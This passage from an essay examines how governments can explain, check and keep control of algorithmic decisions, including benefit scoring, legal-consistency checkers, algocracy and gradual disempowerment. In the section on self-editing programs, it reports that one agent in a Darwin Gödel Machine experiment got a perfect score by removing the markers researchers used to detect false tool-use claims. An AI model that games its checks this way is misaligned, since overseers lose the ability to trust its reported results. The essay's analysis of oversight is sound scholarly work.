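- rent: 35 / 150 = 0.23
- addresses: 2 / 1 = 2

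The letter would mention income. If rents typically differed by €200, the distance for rent would drop to 0.18 and the letter would mention rent instead. It would not mention addresses in either case, even though the address criterion has no basis in the statute and may disadvantage migrants. A better rule would require the city to report every fact that would have changed the result by itself. That is easy with four facts, but with Rotterdam's 315 inputs the letter could be very long.

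A counterfactual also covers only the values the city tried. In a random forest, an income of €1,490 can lead to a grant and one of €1,470 to a refusal, so the tenant cannot assume that any lower income would qualify. The city may also retrain the forest before she applies again, so she could move to a more expensive flat because of the letter and still be refused.

### Checking the letter against the law

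Software can test a different property of an explanation, which is whether the stated reason would justify the decision in law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The method has four steps:

1. A language model translates each provision of the regulations into a logical rule and stores it with its section number.
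2. The model translates the reason in the agency's letter into the same form.
3. The program adds the facts of the case.
4. A solver, which is software that searches for contradictions, determines whether the rules, facts, reason and decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it lists the provisions in conflict.

In one case, San Diego County had ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. He received $728.11 a month from his job and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The income limit for eligibility was $2,082, so the solver found the letter consistent. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the correct provision.

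They did the same with 50 appeal cases, each in its original and its reversed form, and the solver was right about 98% of the time. It was less precise in identifying the conflicting provisions. On a scale where 1 means identifying exactly the right ones, it scored from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

Reversing the decision makes the test easy because it produces explanations no agency would send, such as that a person will get benefits because they earn too much. Real mistakes are usually subtler. The San Diego man testified that somebody had told him his unemployment benefits would not count as income. They did count, but a checker that starts from the total of $2,678.41 does not test whether they should be included. South Africa's bank check would also have passed, because a letter saying that an applicant's income exceeded R624 is consistent with the rule if the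 checker does not test whether a loan from a cousin is income.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that the checker tests the justification, not the decision or the model behind it, so a lawful reason that played no part in the decision would pass. They also accept that logical rules cannot fully capture the discretion involved in much of welfare law.

The checker would still help the tenant. If the city's draft letter gave her income as the reason, the solver would compare €1,550 with €1,600 and report a contradiction. It works well alongside counterfactuals, because rerunning the forest shows whether the stated reason affected the decision, and the solver shows whether the law allows that reason. An agency could avoid both checks by giving a vague reason such as "your overall circumstances", so a duty to explain would have to require reasons specific enough to test.

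### Explaining the system to everyone

Some proposals would also have agencies explain themselves to the public as a whole. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people may not accept the authority of a system that governs them, even if it works well, because they want to know who made the rules and how to challenge them. If an agency cannot explain each decision, Abiri would have it publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do. People facing serious consequences would get a short letter with reasons and a second look at their case. Abiri also calls for public rulebooks and logs of changes.

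In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw on a distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it. They also warn that transparency wrongly assumes a system will stay the same while people examine it.

Publishing the city's forest model would be transparency in name only for nearly everyone. The city could instead publish a few hundred invented applicants with the model's result for each, and update the list with every new version of the model. A tenants' group could then see that two applicants who differ only in their number of addresses get different results.

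Abiri's principles are harder to rely on. A city could sincerely publish the principle that it helps everyone below the legal ceiling while its random forest rejects some of them. Abiri judges a system by whether people accept its authority as rightful, but they may accept one that does not follow its published principles until somebody tests it.

### Whether explaining cases validates the method

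Giving every applicant a correct explanation would not validate the city's random forest. Suppose 2,000 applicants meet the legal conditions, and half have had one address while the other half have moved often and had three. The forest refuses 50 of the first group and 200 of the second. All 250 could receive a letter giving a true explanation about their income, but none could tell from it that applicants with three addresses were four times as likely to be refused.

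The letters also cover only mistakes that hurt the applicant. The Canadian directive focuses on refusals, and Article 86 applies only if the person considers the decision harmful. A family that gets the grant by mistake on €3,000 a month has no reason to ask why. A letter also doesn't show whether the city is still using the version it approved, unless it includes the version number and someone checks it against the log.

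The Vienna court's expert asked for a year of scores because checking one person's score requires records about other people, as it did in Houston. Under the CJEU's ruling, those records might be disclosed only to a regulator or a court.

Supporters of individual explanations can reply that validation is not their main purpose. The judges wanted the customer to be able to contest her own refusal, which requires reasons she can understand. Complaints can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. If a fault affects 200 refused tenants, and each has a 2% chance of noticing it in the letter and complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). If it affects only ten, the chance is about 18%. Individual explanations are therefore fairly good at exposing common faults that are visible in a letter, but poor at exposing rare ones.

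## The argument that governments could lose control of their own decisions

Loss of control means that people can no longer understand, correct or stop what a system does in their name. This is worse than a city being unable to check its random forest, because the city can go back to a formula or to caseworkers. One uncheckable system would lead to a government that cannot check itself only if such systems spread, officials forgot how to work without them, and voters, courts and parliaments let this happen.

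### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known philosophical version of the argument is Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An algocracy is a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which gather and sort the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. Danaher does not mean that machines seize power, and officials may still sign every decision. The argument runs as follows:

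1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise comes from a debate about epistocracy, or rule by the most knowledgeable. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. The philosopher David Estlund objected that a government must also justify itself with reasons that the people it rules can understand. Danaher applies this objection to algorithms that get better results than people.

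Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and dispute the factors a system uses to pick returns to audit, not just know that it finds likely tax evaders. They would not have to follow every calculation.

Amazon's warehouses illustrate the second premise. Software assigns each product to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but a worker cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public offices will become similarly hard for people to understand as they add one program on top of another. An expert might understand each program separately and still not know what they do together.

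Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. If a system is too complex, the reviewer cannot judge it, and if only specialists can follow it, citizens have to trust the specialists. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant would not help much either, because most people would have to trust whoever built it. Danaher thinks the best of several unpromising options is to combine a legal right to review with technology that improves people's own mental abilities, though that technology may not arrive in time.

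The second premise is too general. Amsterdam's Smart Check was easier to examine than a caseworker's suspicions, and governments can usually choose a similarly readable model for benefit files. The premise is more convincing for language models and large networks of linked databases.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the first premise. It accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because opaque government leads to violations of people's rights and of the duties owed to them. On this view, a refused applicant might be wronged because she cannot appeal effectively, not because the model is complex. The paper adds that machines do not seem to have these duties, so standards meant for human rulers may not fit them. That matters less when a public body uses the machine, because the body still has its duties. The court in Houston, for example, held the school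 district responsible for relying on a formula that it could not check.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. They think that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this need.

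If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead of from wages, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Automated security forces would remove another check, since police officers and soldiers can refuse an order. Automated administration would also remove a check, because officials use their judgement when they apply a rule.

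Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes. A state that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might fall behind its rivals. Software can also be cheaper than officials, and it does not take bribes or form factions. People could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Lost expertise would make the change hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace. Consider a hypothetical benefits office that decides 10,000 applications a month, with 50 caseworkers handling 200 each. After automating the work, it keeps five caseworkers for unusual cases. If the system fails, those five can decide only 1,000 applications a month, so the backlog grows by 9,000 each month. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year and their replacements never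 learn to decide cases by hand, fewer than half of the staff will know how after seven years (0.9^7 = 48%).

The public might see better services and less crime in the meantime. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. American agencies have already tried using language models to draft rules. Reviewing the systems could become so complex that the reviewers would need AI too.

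Some remedies could also make people more dependent. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, citizens would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process. They think it could end in human extinction. We can learn little about a claim that large from welfare scores and border tests, but we can learn something about the first steps towards that outcome.

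### How far the first steps have gone

Some evidence suggests that officials rely on AI recommendations. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that Polish clerks questioned fewer than 1% of an AI system's recommendations on employment support, even though their job was to review them. The recommendations may have been good, or the clerks may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. The system appears to be Poland's scoring of unemployed people, which the government ended in 2019 after the constitutional court objected to its legal basis. The state therefore still had control of the system, although the clerks may have lost control of individual decisions.

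In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book mainly about Sweden, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that officials often find it hard to reject a decision that a system proposes. In those cases, the legal difference between a system supporting a decision and making it means little in practice. They also warn that governments are handing critical functions to technology companies. However, they blame most AI scandals mainly on public institutions that were unprepared for the systems or did not take responsibility for them, rather than on the technology. If they are right, better-run institutions could prevent much of this loss of control.

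The argument from competition is weaker for a welfare office than for an army. A city's welfare office has no rival that will take its claimants if it works slowly, though it must keep to a budget. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, identifies their assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Public bodies do interrupt it. Houston dropped its teacher scores, and Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Dutch probation service stopped using their models. But these bodies could still do the work in other ways. Amsterdam would have found it much harder to end its pilot if it had dismissed its caseworkers ten years earlier.

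### The case for AI technocracy

A technocracy is government by experts, and an AI technocracy would give much of the experts' role to machines. Its defenders can accept nearly all the facts above and still favour it if people keep control and have a backup. Elected politicians would set the goals, AI systems would find the best way to reach them, and officials could overrule the systems or switch them off, with trained staff ready to take over.

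This arrangement could have large benefits. Danaher notes that tax agencies are often short of staff and that software can find patterns in financial records that officials miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Citizens might reasonably accept a method they don't fully understand if it treats them better and they can vote to replace it.

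The defence argues persuasively that a government has more control if it can set a system's goals and stop it than if it can read every rule but cannot change any. But goals are hard to state completely, which is why Greece left its travel grey list to officials.

The backup also has to be able to do the system's work. In the benefits office, five caseworkers with an off switch could stop the system but not replace it. The office could give 1,000 randomly chosen applications a month to staff who do not see the system's answer. That would keep five caseworkers in practice, and they could train others in an emergency. The office could also regularly compare their decisions with the system's. But it would have to keep paying a tenth of its original staff, and a finance ministry might well see those salaries as waste in any year when nothing went wrong.

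Another reply is that governments already depend on knowledge that few people can check. A health minister cannot verify an epidemiologist's model, and most voters cannot verify the minister's decision. Danaher answers that this dependence is a compromise we should not preserve if we can avoid it, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

His answer is a major concession, since it means that governments have never fully met his first premise. A better distinction is whether anyone can check the method. Other epidemiologists can examine the minister's model and disagree with it in public. They can do the same with a language model's report if it cites its evidence. If a black-box model produces a number by a method that no expert can follow, outsiders can only test its results. A mistake in a widely used model may also affect every office that uses it at once,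 whereas independent experts are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### Programs that edit their own code

Fears about losing control often involve a program that rewrites its own code, and researchers have built such programs. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

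Their program starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions.
2. That agent's records of failed and successful tasks go to a language model, which proposes an improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in its own code.
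4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the program had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

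The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents from the archive never changed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the program editable, including the part that decides what to improve.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools and way of working | Editable | Editable |
| The procedure for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable |
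| The choice of which version to build on | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| The language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| The tests | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents added a memory and a record of which changes had worked, without anyone asking for either. They also got better at making improvements. Researchers applied the improvement procedure they had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to a new task, grading mathematics. Within 50 rounds, it raised the score from 0 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the original procedure did not raise it at all. The experiments did not show improvement that keeps accelerating, but the paper warns that such systems could change far faster than people can audit them.

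Both programs ran in isolated environments and kept a history of their changes. This history was useful in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tried to stop agents from claiming that they had used a tool when they had not. According to Sakana AI, a company involved in the work, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. The score alone would have misled the researchers, but they traced the removal through the history of code changes. A program that edits its own code can therefore be easier to audit than a neural network that people retrain, because an auditor can read each edit.

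A history of an agent's changes is less useful if they take effect before anyone reads it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. An agency that used such an agent could approve the starting version and the limits on changes, but not the version that finished the task.

### What AI companies do and what governments run

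The companies that supply governments now use AI to build AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that in October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

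The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give AI more credit. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article defines this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. People could still be steering most of the changes, but his claim is harder to reconcile with the lack of a speed-up. AI's help may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, or the situation may have changed since October. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial interest in making the lab's progress sound impressive.

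A welfare office normally uses a locked model or hand-coded rules, not a program that rewrites itself, so AI self-improvement is more likely to reach governments through their suppliers. A ministry that uses Gemini may get a new version that AI helped to build, though its officials might have approved only the old one. The ministry can still test the new version before switching if its contract gives it time and the old version remains available. If suppliers release new models more often, ministries will have less time to test each one.

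### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". Diella had previously been an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Albania's national information agency had developed it with Microsoft, using a language model from OpenAI.

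Legally, a person still answered for the virtual minister, because a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. The opposition considered the appointment unconstitutional. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent someone from manipulating the system.

Diella addressed parliament in a recorded video, and Rama announced that it would have 83 "children", meaning assistants for his party's members of parliament. But by the end of 2025, Diella was not publicly known to have awarded any tenders. That December, anti-corruption prosecutors put the head of the information agency and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever its outcome, the case shows a weakness in the plan, because the people who write the software's instructions, choose its data and buy its components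 can take bribes even if the software cannot.

A losing bidder in Albania can complain to the Public Procurement Commission. If Diella starts to score bids, the commission will need the published criteria, every bid, the exact instructions given to the model and the same version of the model, so that it can rerun the scoring with one bid changed. The information agency could provide most of that, but only the supplier can keep an old version of the model available. Without this material, the commission could check whether the winning bid met the legal conditions, but it could not find out why that bid beat the others.

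Albania's government has announced that it is giving up control, but so far it has given little evidence of doing so. Rama could also end the experiment, because the state ran tenders for decades without Diella.

### Signs that a government is losing control

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence humans have lost across whole societies, for instance by tracking how complex legislation becomes and how large a role AI plays in legal processes. An individual agency can look for more specific signs.

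| Sign | How to test for it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot do the work without the system | Turn it off in one office for a week and count the decisions | South Africa's government says staff could never process 15 million grant checks a month by hand |
| Nobody can reverse a change | Restore last year's version and rerun a fixed set of cases | An agency whose supplier has withdrawn the old language model |
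| Nobody outside the supplier can reproduce a result | Recompute 100 past decisions | Houston's teacher scores |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | Add wrong recommendations and count how many they catch | Polish clerks, though nobody is known to have run this test |
| Staff need another AI system to check the first | Have people verify a sample without AI | The US plan to process 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours |
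| The agency cannot carry out a court order without stopping the service | Rehearse a change that a court might order | South Africa's government warned that payments would stop if a court ordered a redesign |

An agency may show one of these signs and still be in control. Few tax authorities could calculate everyone's bill by hand, but they can hire programmers to repair or replace their software, and other people can check the programmers' work. The time this takes is important because a month without a subsistence grant can leave people hungry, while a month without new parking permits is a nuisance.

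South Africa appears twice in the table, although any programmer could follow its grant checks. A system that people can understand can still become almost as hard to stop as a black box. The grant checks are hard to stop because so many people depend on the payments and the government has no other way to decide who gets them.
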